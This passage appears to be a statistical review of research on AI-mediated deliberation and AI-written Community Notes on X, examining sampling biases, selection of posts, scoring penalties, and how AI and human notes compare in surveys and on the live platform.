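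A homogeneous pool could therefore understate the system's advantage and overstate its absolute results. The rate of unanimous support is especially sensitive to the makeup of the pool. If each person independently has an 85% chance of accepting a statement, all five members of a group accept it 44% of the time. If each person's chance falls to 75% in a more varied population, the rate drops to 24%.

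A good average can also hide poor results for part of the population. In their later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues take the assembly's results as a sign that the system can tolerate some demographic imbalance in its training data, but they call for targeted tests of subgroups. A sample of 200 is too small for most such tests. If 50 members were over 65, the margin of error on a percentage for that group would be about 14 points. The researchers also warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. Matching the sample on ethnicity and region wouldn't reveal this problem without separate results for those people.

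### Who stays away

People who dislike the idea of AI in politics may never become raters. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested this in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, drawn from an online panel with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three tasks randomly attributed to AI and three to people. After each description, participants rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

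| Share above the midpoint of the scale | Human facilitation | AI facilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect a good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

AI facilitation reduced interest by an average of 0.30 points on the seven-point scale, and by more among people who saw AI as a risk to society. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's estimates imply a drop of about 0.13 points for people whose concern was one standard deviation below average and about 0.47 points for those one standard deviation above. People were also especially hesitant about using AI to summarise content, map arguments and combine opinions, the tasks most like consensus search. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about equally.

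The researchers asked people who had shown little or no interest in an AI-facilitated session to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

Income, education and having young children didn't significantly predict interest in taking part, whether the facilitator was AI or human, but political interest and enjoyment of hard thinking did. An organiser could therefore match a sample on income and education and still recruit too many people who are interested in politics and too few who distrust AI.

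A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for the mediator experiment. If AI attracted nobody new, the fall from 47.4% to 40.0% means it would put off about 16% of the people who would otherwise be interested. Suppose the remaining 84% choose the AI's statement 56% of the time, and those who stay away would have chosen it only 40% of the time. Its win rate among everyone would then be about 53.5%. The AI would lose its lead only if those who stayed away would have chosen its statement less than 18% of the time. The bias could be larger, because AI may also attract some enthusiasts who wouldn't join otherwise.

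Nobody knows whether this happened in the UK experiments. The main text of the *Science* paper doesn't make clear whether people knew when they signed up that an algorithm would write the group statements. If they didn't know, dislike of AI couldn't have kept them from joining. Payment may also have persuaded some sceptics to take part.

Participants in the German survey reacted to short descriptions and never used an AI facilitator, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive. Each person also saw both AI and human versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference. But people deciding whether to accept a real invitation usually haven't tried AI facilitation either, so first impressions will often determine who turns up.

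### Unequal stakes

Even a representative sample may give too little influence to the people whom a decision affects most. If a policy affects 2% of adults, a representative sample of 200 will include about four of them, and about nine in ten groups of five will have none. On asylum, a sample of UK residents leaves out the people who want to enter the country. The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that deliberation should include the people affected, and Palomo Hernández applies it to the design of tools like the Habermas Machine.

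Equal votes can also be a problem within a group. Suppose five people discuss a new road, and one of them would lose a home. They rate two statements as follows.

| | Four other residents | Resident who would lose a home | Equal weights | Triple weight for that resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 each | 2 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Statement B | 5 each | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, A has the higher average, but B's is higher if the affected resident's rating has more than 1.33 times the weight of anyone else's. For B to win an election between the two, that resident would need more than four votes. Tessler and colleagues consider the Habermas Machine's simulated election fair because every vote counts equally, but this gives a mild preference the same weight as the loss of a home.

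Tessler, Evans and colleagues don't directly answer this objection, although they recognise that a decision can burden people who took no part in the discussion. They argue AI could reduce this problem by allowing many more people to take part. Their opening example is a reform of the US rules for allocating donated kidneys, whose organisers encouraged everyone affected to contribute. That process took 20 years, and the researchers hope AI could make similar consultations much faster.

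Larger discussions would include more of the people affected without increasing their share of the votes. A voting rule that amplifies minority voices would help the resident in the example, but the minority and the people with high stakes aren't always the same people.

Organisers could give more weight to the votes of people with more at stake, but they would have to decide who those people are, and participants would have a reason to exaggerate their stakes. A simpler approach is to recruit extra people from the affected group and report their ratings separately. Readers could then see whether a statement that most people like is also acceptable to those it would disadvantage, without having to agree on how much each group's votes should count.

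## Did Supernotes beat the best human notes in a survey?

In a survey of people from the left and the right, participants chose the AI's note over the best human one about three quarters of the time. But De and colleagues tested only posts where their model had predicted the AI's note would win.

Most proposed Community Notes never appear in public. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note ever gets enough support from people who usually disagree. Researchers built Supernotes to address this. Each Supernote is a single note that a language model writes by merging several human notes still waiting for that support.

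The example in the paper is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of people if re-elected. One human note said the president lacked the authority and cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another predicted that Biden wouldn't do it. A third described a plan to keep medical debt out of credit reports. The Supernote combined the legal point with the credit-report plan, cited a source for each, and left out the prediction.

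For each post, GPT-4o mini writes 100 candidate notes from different selections and orderings of the human notes. It also receives the tags that raters attached to those notes, such as "argumentative or biased language". The system then predicts how a random jury of Community Notes raters would judge each candidate and returns the one with the highest bridging score.

### The survey

De and colleagues recruited 42 adults in the US through CloudResearch Connect, a service that pays people to take part in studies. Half described themselves as left-leaning and half as right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100, along with the Supernote and the best human note for each post.

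The notes appeared in random order with nothing to show who had written them. Participants rated each note as "not helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "helpful", judged it on five qualities, and chose the more helpful of the two.

Everyone also rated ten other human notes on posts about US politics. These notes had sharply divided Community Notes users, so a participant's ratings helped indicate which side that person usually takes. De and colleagues used the ratings to estimate each participant's position on the platform's axis of disagreement, which they needed to calculate bridging scores.

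| Measure | Supernote | Best human note |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as more helpful | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Chosen when the participant rated both "helpful" | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Mean helpfulness, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Mean bridging score | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The second row leaves out every pair in which the participant found either note lacking. The Supernote's lead shrinks but remains large, so it didn't come only from comparisons with bad notes.

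Participants also rated the Supernotes higher on all five qualities: sources, clarity, coverage of the post's claims, context, and freedom from argument or bias. The biggest differences were in context and sources, as we would expect from a note that merges material from several others. A person merging the same notes might have done as well, but the survey didn't test this. It also measured how helpful the notes seemed, and no fact-checkers verified them.

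### Which posts were included?

De and colleagues used only recent English posts with fewer than 280 characters and no video, and froze each post one hour after its third note.

The first rule excluded any post on which a human note had already reached helpful status. A Supernote would add little to such a post, but the rule also removed the human writers' clearest successes. The "best existing note" in the survey was therefore the best of those that hadn't yet reached helpful status.

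These notes weren't necessarily poor. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed all the main checks in X's core scoring model except the minimum score. About a third would have passed that too if more people had rated them the same way. Some of the human notes in the survey may likewise have been good but had been up for only an hour or two.

The second rule required the model to score the Supernote above both the best human note and 0.4, the threshold for helpful status. The survey therefore included only posts where the model had predicted that the Supernote would win, so 75.2% is the win rate for those posts, not for Supernotes in general.

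De and colleagues don't report how many posts failed this rule. Suppose the model predicted a win on 40% of otherwise eligible posts, and participants would have chosen the Supernote only 45% of the time on the rest. The win rate across all these posts would then be about 57%.

The rule doesn't make 75.2% wrong for the posts that passed, because participants made their choices after the selection. This may be the most useful figure for a platform that would show a Supernote only when the model predicts a win. That platform would also need to know how often the model predicts one, since a system that produced a Supernote for only one post in fifty would help very little, even if it won three quarters of the time.

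### Why did the scores fall from above 0.4 to 0.32?

Every Supernote in the survey had a predicted bridging score above 0.4, but the average score from participants' ratings was 0.32, too low for helpful status. Some of this drop is probably prediction error, including the usual overestimate that comes from picking the candidate with the highest predicted score. The scoring method also lowers the score of any well-liked note with few ratings, and each Supernote had only about five.

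Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give a general form of the pull described earlier. If a note has $k$ ratings that average $\bar r$ after the model adjusts them for leniency and viewpoint, its score is

$$\text{score}=\bar r\times\frac{k}{k+\lambda}$$

where λ is the penalty on the note's score.

The size of the pull depends on λ, for which researchers report different values. Wojcik and colleagues set it at 0.15. Andreou and Sirivianos also use 0.15, which they say matches X's published code. Laprevotte calculates that λ is effectively 8.97 on X today, because the platform multiplies the penalty by the average number of ratings per note, about 60. If De and colleagues' software did the same using only the survey's ratings, the multiplier would have been about five and the effective λ about 0.76.

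| λ | Share of the score kept with five ratings | Score of a note with $\bar r$ = 0.40 | $\bar r$ needed for a score of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 97% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.76 | 87% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 8.97 | 36% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The adjusted average of 0.89 in the last row is implausible, because participants' ratings of the Supernotes averaged 0.76 before any adjustment, and the adjustment normally lowers them. With either of the smaller penalties, the pull would explain some but not all of the drop.

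The results also suggest that something compressed the bridging scores. People rated the Supernotes 0.18 higher than the human notes, but the bridging scores differed by only 0.08. The same people rated both kinds of note, so their leniency affects both equally. Without a penalty, the two gaps should therefore be similar, unless the adjustment for viewpoint differed between the notes.

The reason may be that the two scores came from different ratings. De and colleagues say they based both scores on the survey responses, but their step-by-step description seems to keep the human notes' scores fixed at the values from the platform's own ratings. If so, only the Supernotes' scores depended on five ratings each. Without the pull, the Supernotes would score roughly 0.42 (the human notes' 0.24 plus the 0.18 advantage), just above the threshold.

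A well-liked note also gets a low score if all its raters come from one side. With five participants drawn at random from an evenly split pool, this happens about 6% of the time.

The simulated jury probably didn't have these problems. De and colleagues don't state its size, but they describe an ordinary least-squares fit with more ratings than it needs, and they mention no penalty. The predicted and measured scores therefore aren't directly comparable, and the difference between them doesn't measure the predictor's error. A fairer check would cut the simulated jury to five people per note, score its ratings the same way as the participants', and compare the results.

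### How precise is 75.2%?

The 42 participants made 12 choices each, or 504 in total. If all the choices were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.752\times 0.248}{504}}\approx 1.9\text{ percentage points}$$

This gives a 95% interval from 71% to 79%, the same as the published one. But a person who likes notes with several links may choose the Supernote nearly every time, so their twelfth choice adds less information than a first choice by someone new.

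A standard correction multiplies the variance by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. De and colleagues don't report this correlation. If it was 0.1, the variance is $1+11\times 0.1=2.1$ times as large, so the 504 choices are worth about 240 independent ones. The interval widens to about 70% to 81%.

Choices about the same post are also correlated, because about five people judged each pair and some Supernotes are much better than others. If that correlation were 0.3, the two corrections together would widen the interval to about 68% to 82%.

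The Supernotes would lead even under the extreme assumption that each participant made the same choice all 12 times. The survey would then amount to 42 independent answers, and the interval would run from about 62% to 88%.

De and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between posts. It gave nearly the same win rate, 0.75, with a p-value below 0.001. They don't say what value they tested the win rate against. Software usually tests against zero, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5, the win rate expected if people had no preference.

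The published interval for the Supernotes' average bridging score, 0.31 to 0.33, needs more caution. It is about a third as wide as the interval for their average helpfulness rating, 0.72 to 0.79, although both depend on the same participants' answers. A strong penalty would have narrowed the interval, but it would also have pulled the average well below 0.32.

### Did both sides prefer the Supernotes?

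De and colleagues recruited equal numbers from the left and the right but didn't report results for each side. A win rate of 75.2% could mean that both sides chose the Supernote about 75% of the time, or that one side chose it 90% of the time and the other 60%.

Because the two sides were equal in number, the 75.2% average means that each side chose the Supernote at least 50.4% of the time, even if the other side chose it every time. Neither side in the sample therefore preferred the human notes overall. By the same reasoning, each side's average helpfulness rating for the Supernotes was at least 0.52, just above "somewhat helpful".

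The bridging score can't replace separate results, because strong approval on one side can make up for weaker approval on the other.

The survey was large enough to distinguish 90% from 60%, but not 78% from 72%. Each side made 252 choices, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points if choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1.

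## Do AI-written notes keep their advantage on the live platform?

On X, people rate AI-written notes slightly higher than human ones when the same person judges both on the same post. That lead is much smaller than in the Supernotes survey, where AI-written notes had a 75.2% win rate, and it doesn't always make them more likely to become public.

The field studies test AI-written notes in general, not consensus search. The system in the most detailed study didn't choose among candidate notes by predicted approval, so the results show how people on different sides receive AI writing on a live platform, but not whether selecting notes that way helps.

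### One AI writer and its human rivals

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI writers that propose Community Notes. These notes carry a visible AI label and need the same cross-group approval from human raters as any other note.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one of these writers and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026 on posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then decided whether each post needed a note, skipped about 36% of them, and wrote notes for the rest without seeing any existing ones.

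A final check discarded notes that had broken links, were too long or got a low score from ClaimOpinion, X's model for predicting whether people will find a note helpful. The score could block a note but couldn't be used to pick the best of several, because there were no alternatives.

The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and the other 783 had no human-written notes. Li and Bakker left out notes by other AI writers and analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

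| Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that reached helpful status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Notes that raters rejected as not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average bridging score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| "Helpful" ratings from left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| "Helpful" ratings from neutral raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| "Helpful" ratings from right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |
| Average bridging score, using only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
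| Better rating when one person rated both (71.0% were ties) | 15.8% | 13.2% |
| Higher bridging score on the same post, each pair counted equally | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Higher bridging score on the same post, each post counted equally | 46.4% | 53.6% |

The human notes look better on helpful status, but the AI-written notes look better on individual ratings.

### How far does the lead extend across the divide?

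Li and Bakker divided raters by rater factor into a left group (below −0.15), a right group (above 0.15) and a group in between. The AI's notes had a higher share of "helpful" ratings in all three groups, but their lead on the right is less certain than it looks in the table.

They also fitted a model to the individual ratings, scored as 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows for differences between notes and for how generous each rater is. For a person with rater factor $f$, the estimated advantage of an AI note is

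$$0.104-0.087f-0.190f^2$$

The AI notes' advantage is about ten percentage points in the centre and ten at $f=-0.5$, but it falls to about one point at $f=0.5$, and above roughly $f=0.55$ the human notes have the advantage. A version of the model that uses three groups instead of a curve gives the AI notes an advantage of 9.5 points on the left and 1.2 points on the right, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero.

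A simple curve can fit badly at its ends, so this doesn't establish that people far to the right prefer human notes. But the evidence that AI notes appeal to the left and the centre is much stronger than the evidence that they appeal to the right.

### The same person rating both notes

The ten-point advantage nearly disappears when the same person rates an AI note and a human note on the same post. Li and Bakker found 21,978 such comparisons by 10,345 people. The AI note got the better rating in about 16% of them, the human note in 13%, and 71% were ties. Excluding ties, the AI note won 54.4% of the time.

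Few people on X choose "somewhat helpful", so in most wins one note is rated 1 and the other 0. The AI's average rating in these comparisons was therefore only about 0.03 higher, compared with 0.104 in the model.

A likely reason for the difference is that people choose what to rate. Someone who rates only one of the notes on a post may do so because they feel strongly about it, and a model that allows for raters' general leniency can't correct for that. The comparisons also give more weight to posts with many raters. The posts that only the AI wrote about don't explain the difference, because the model still gives 0.096 without them.

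The published test of the 54.4% result implies a 95% interval of about 52.7% to 56.1%. The test accounts for repeated comparisons by the same person, but not for agreement between people who compared the same pair of notes. There were 1,186 pairs, with about five untied comparisons each. If two people's judgments of the same pair had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about 52% to 57%, or further if a few pairs received most of the comparisons.

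The Supernotes survey's win rate was much higher, but its notes were unlabelled and a model had preselected its posts.

### Counting pairs or counting posts

When AI and human notes on the same post are compared by bridging score, the AI's win rate is 52.3% or 46.4%, depending on how the posts are weighted. For example, if one post has an AI note and nine worse human notes, and nine other posts each have an AI note and one better human note, the AI wins nine of the 18 pairs, or 50%, but wins on only one of the ten posts.

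Li and Bakker had 1,020 pairs from 606 posts. The 95% interval is 49.2% to 55.3% for the first win rate and 42.8% to 50.1% for the second, so neither clearly differs from an even split. The second rate is lower, which suggests that the AI won more often on posts with several human notes. Neither rate measures how the AI's note did against the best human note on each post, which was the harder test in the Supernotes survey.

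### Late notes get fewer ratings

AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On the posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

The scoring penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Under Laprevotte's estimate of the penalty on X, a note with 51 ratings needs an adjusted average of about 0.47 to reach helpful status, and one with 22 needs about 0.56.

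Li and Bakker tried to remove this disadvantage by comparing only notes with a minimum number of ratings, or only notes that appeared on the same post at about the same time.

| Notes compared | AI notes with helpful status | Human notes with helpful status | AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
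| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Written within 60 minutes | 21.6% | 22.8% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Written within 90 minutes | 19.5% | 20.1% | 0.27 | 0.24 |

When AI and human notes appeared at about the same time, they received similar numbers of ratings, and the human notes had only a slight lead in helpful status. The AI notes' late arrival therefore probably explains much of the original gap. But only 190 AI notes appeared within 60 minutes of a human one, and the interval for the estimated difference in that group runs from about eight points in favour of the human notes to four in favour of the AI's.

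The minimum-rating comparison is weaker because the 30-rating threshold keeps 64% of human notes but only 42% of AI notes. It also mixes notes from different posts. On posts that had both kinds of note, 23.9% of AI notes with at least 30 ratings reached helpful status, compared with 27.0% of human notes, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Together, these checks suggest that the two kinds of note are about equally likely to become public when they get equal exposure.

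X also changed the scoring system during the study. According to Laprevotte, it introduced a second scoring model on 10 November 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The change may have helped the AI's notes more than the human ones, since the AI's notes had fewer ratings.

### What using the same raters fixes

For their main test of bridging scores, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then recalculated the scores. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. AI notes had an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes. After adjusting for differences between posts, AI notes scored 0.019 higher (p = 0.010 after correcting for multiple tests).

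The method ensures that rival notes have the same number of ratings from the same people, so a late note can't lose because fewer people saw it or because the people who saw it rated more harshly. The selected raters were similar to the full group in leniency and political position.

But each note had only about eight ratings, so the penalty shrinks the gap between the scores. Without it, the lead would be roughly 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how the software sets the penalty. This range is close to the 0.03 from people who rated both notes and is the best available estimate of the AI's advantage in this study.

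Too few notes reached helpful status under these conditions to show a difference: 2.40% of the AI's and 1.89% of the human ones.

Using the same raters doesn't control for the order in which they read the notes, which X's data don't record. Someone who has already read a good human note may find the AI's note redundant. Or the human note may persuade them that the post is misleading and make them more receptive to the AI's.

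### AI labels and volunteer raters

Raters could also see which notes came from AI, which may have biased their ratings for or against those notes. Researchers could find out whether it did only by hiding the label from a random group of raters, which would need X's cooperation.

The reasons people gave for their ratings suggest that they were responding to more than the label. They were more likely to credit the AI's notes with good sources (58.2% compared with 51.2%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15.4% compared with 22.3%). But they were also more likely to say that a note wasn't needed (36.6% compared with 25.7%), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. The Supernotes survey was unlikely to reveal this weakness because every post in it already had at least three human notes.

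Community Notes raters also choose to take part and usually rate notes on posts from their own feeds. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users and marks the resulting ratings in its public data. Laprevotte used those ratings to compare rules for publishing notes. Researchers could also use them to compare AI and human notes, but the comparison would still leave out people who never joined the programme.

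### Why do platform-wide figures favour AI?

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers nearly all notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Of 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers, 18.0% reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of 392,451 human notes. This study and Li and Bakker's measure different things, although their results appear to contradict each other.

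| Study | AI notes included | Human notes included | AI helpful rate | Human helpful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One writer's | Those on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Purnell | 24 writers' | All on the platform | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The rate for human-written notes doubles when the comparison includes only posts that Li and Bakker's AI wrote about. Users had already flagged those posts, so people wanted a note and were probably available to rate one. On other posts, volunteers can write notes even if hardly anyone sees the post. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than ten ratings, which in practice is too few to earn helpful status.

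This also explains how Li and Bakker's AI writer could do worse than human notes on the same posts and still have a higher helpful rate than 84.7% of human writers. Most of those people were writing about less promising posts.

In 17.6% of the human notes in Purnell's total, the writer says the post is not misleading, an option X doesn't give AI writers. But even if none of those notes reached helpful status, removing them would raise the human rate only to about 10.9%. Human volunteers also write many notes about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers rarely cover.

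The result also depends on which AI writers are included. From November to January, about 19% of notes from all AI writers were rated helpful, so Li and Bakker's rate was below average. If human notes on the other AI writers' posts were also rated helpful about 18% of the time, AI and human notes would be roughly level. Nobody has shown that those posts were comparable, but the calculation suggests that most of Purnell's gap could come from differences in which posts people and AI write notes on.

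X also lets more successful AI writers submit more notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI writer must pass quality checks on 50 trial notes before people see its work. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that reach helpful status minus the share that raters reject. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. The best AI writers therefore have far more weight in the platform-wide average.

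Individual human writers also vary widely in how often their notes are rated helpful. In the news site Indicator's 2025 list of top contributors, one person had 53 helpful notes out of 69, while another had 42 out of 415. Li and Bakker studied only an AI writer whose methods they could document, and refer readers to Gong and Wu's 2026 analysis for a description of all the AI writers.

### Notes that never get a verdict

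Purnell argues that helpful status is an unfair measure because most notes never get a verdict, and proposes counting only those that raters have either approved or rejected. Among those notes, raters approved 88.8% of the AI-written ones and 68.5% of the human-written ones.

Li and Bakker's result reverses under the same measure, which counts only notes that received a verdict. About 92% of those AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 81% of the human ones, although a smaller share of all AI notes reached helpful status. Fewer AI notes were rejected, but more ended up without a decision.

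Purnell's 88.8% covers only about a fifth of the AI notes because it leaves out undecided ones. Too few people saw some of those notes, but many people rated others without the two sides agreeing, which is the failure that matters most for consensus.

Purnell uses these success rates to predict that 6,193 of 7,040 under-reviewed AI notes would reach helpful status if enough people rated them. That is probably far too high, because only 29.4% of Li and Bakker's AI notes reached helpful status even among those with at least 50 ratings. At that rate, about 2,070 of the 7,040 notes would reach it. The true number could be higher than 2,070, because Purnell had already removed notes whose early ratings were sharply polarised.

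### Notes that people help AI revise

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. Grok drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok writes new versions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period.

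The 1.8% figure doesn't show that human suggestions make AI notes worse, because X treats each version as a new note and replaced drafts may count as failures. If the 1.8% is a share of versions, about 345 versions were helpful, so at most 3.3% of the posts got a helpful collaborative note.

Lack of ratings is a bigger problem. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. Most collaborative notes therefore had little chance of reaching helpful status. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

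The posts also differed. No human or AI had proposed an ordinary note on 76.5% of them, and these posts may have been harder to check or less widely seen.

The study found that the last version of a collaborative note scored higher than the first on average, and that the best version scored higher still. The best version can't score below the first, so that comparison is partly circular. The improvement in the last version is better evidence, but X is quicker to replace drafts that raters reject. As in Nello's trial, some of those drafts would probably have scored higher the second time without any revision, and the study has no second ratings of unrevised drafts for comparison.

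### AI's share of visible notes

Within a year, AI went from writing a small share of Community Notes to writing about half of those the public sees. In Purnell's data, its share of proposed notes rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026. Over the whole period, AI wrote 7.4% of proposed notes and 13.9% of those that reached helpful status. Indicator found that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

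X now owns the largest AI writer, Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who work on X's Community Notes team, report that it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones in June 2026. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to reach helpful status as notes from other writers.

These shares don't show that people prefer AI notes to human ones. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no person had proposed a note, so raters had no human alternative. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note. Some volunteers may also never have seen the post, or may have decided it was too late to write their own.

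AI notes may also have lost the timing disadvantage that Li and Bakker found. By June 2026, the Community Writer had the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where someone else also wrote one. Researchers repeating the earlier study now might have to correct for an advantage in exposure instead.

In September 2026, when the latest figures end, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day was 86.0% higher than just before AI writers arrived. AI probably caused much of this growth, but the second scoring model that X introduced in November 2025 could account for some of it.

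### A live system that selects among drafts

The Community Writer is the closest thing to a live test of selection by predicted approval. Two versions of Grok each write up to three drafts for a post, and ClaimOpinion picks the draft from each version that people seem most likely to find helpful. ClaimOpinion learned from past rating tags and note outcomes, so it accounts for cross-group approval only indirectly. Unlike the Supernotes predictor, it doesn't predict how particular people or opposing sides would rate a note.

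Models other than ClaimOpinion do most of the filtering. Before Grok writes a draft, one model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. After ClaimOpinion chooses the drafts, further models reject those that seem unlikely to succeed. Across the four main feeds of posts, the system submitted notes on about 19% of the posts for which it had a draft, and about 9% of those posts got a helpful note from it.

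The system also deletes notes that seem likely to fail based on their first real ratings, sometimes after only three. Deleting them helps the system produce 52% of helpful notes while using only 22% of raters' work, but this step relies on people's reactions rather than predicted approval. It would also make the system look better on Purnell's measure, because a deleted note may never receive a rejection.

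Miller and colleagues don't compare the chosen drafts with random ones, so their results can't show how much choosing the draft contributes. A system that picked good posts and submitted a random draft might do nearly as well. Nobody appears to have published a live comparison of this kind.

X could run such an experiment quickly. The Community Writer would submit the draft with the highest predicted helpfulness on some posts and a random draft on others, with everything else unchanged. Detecting an increase in the helpful rate from 9% to 11% would take about 7,000 posts, and the Community Writer submitted notes on more than five times that many in four weeks. The system already randomises some of its work, since it could submit a second note from the other version of Grok on a random 10% of posts.
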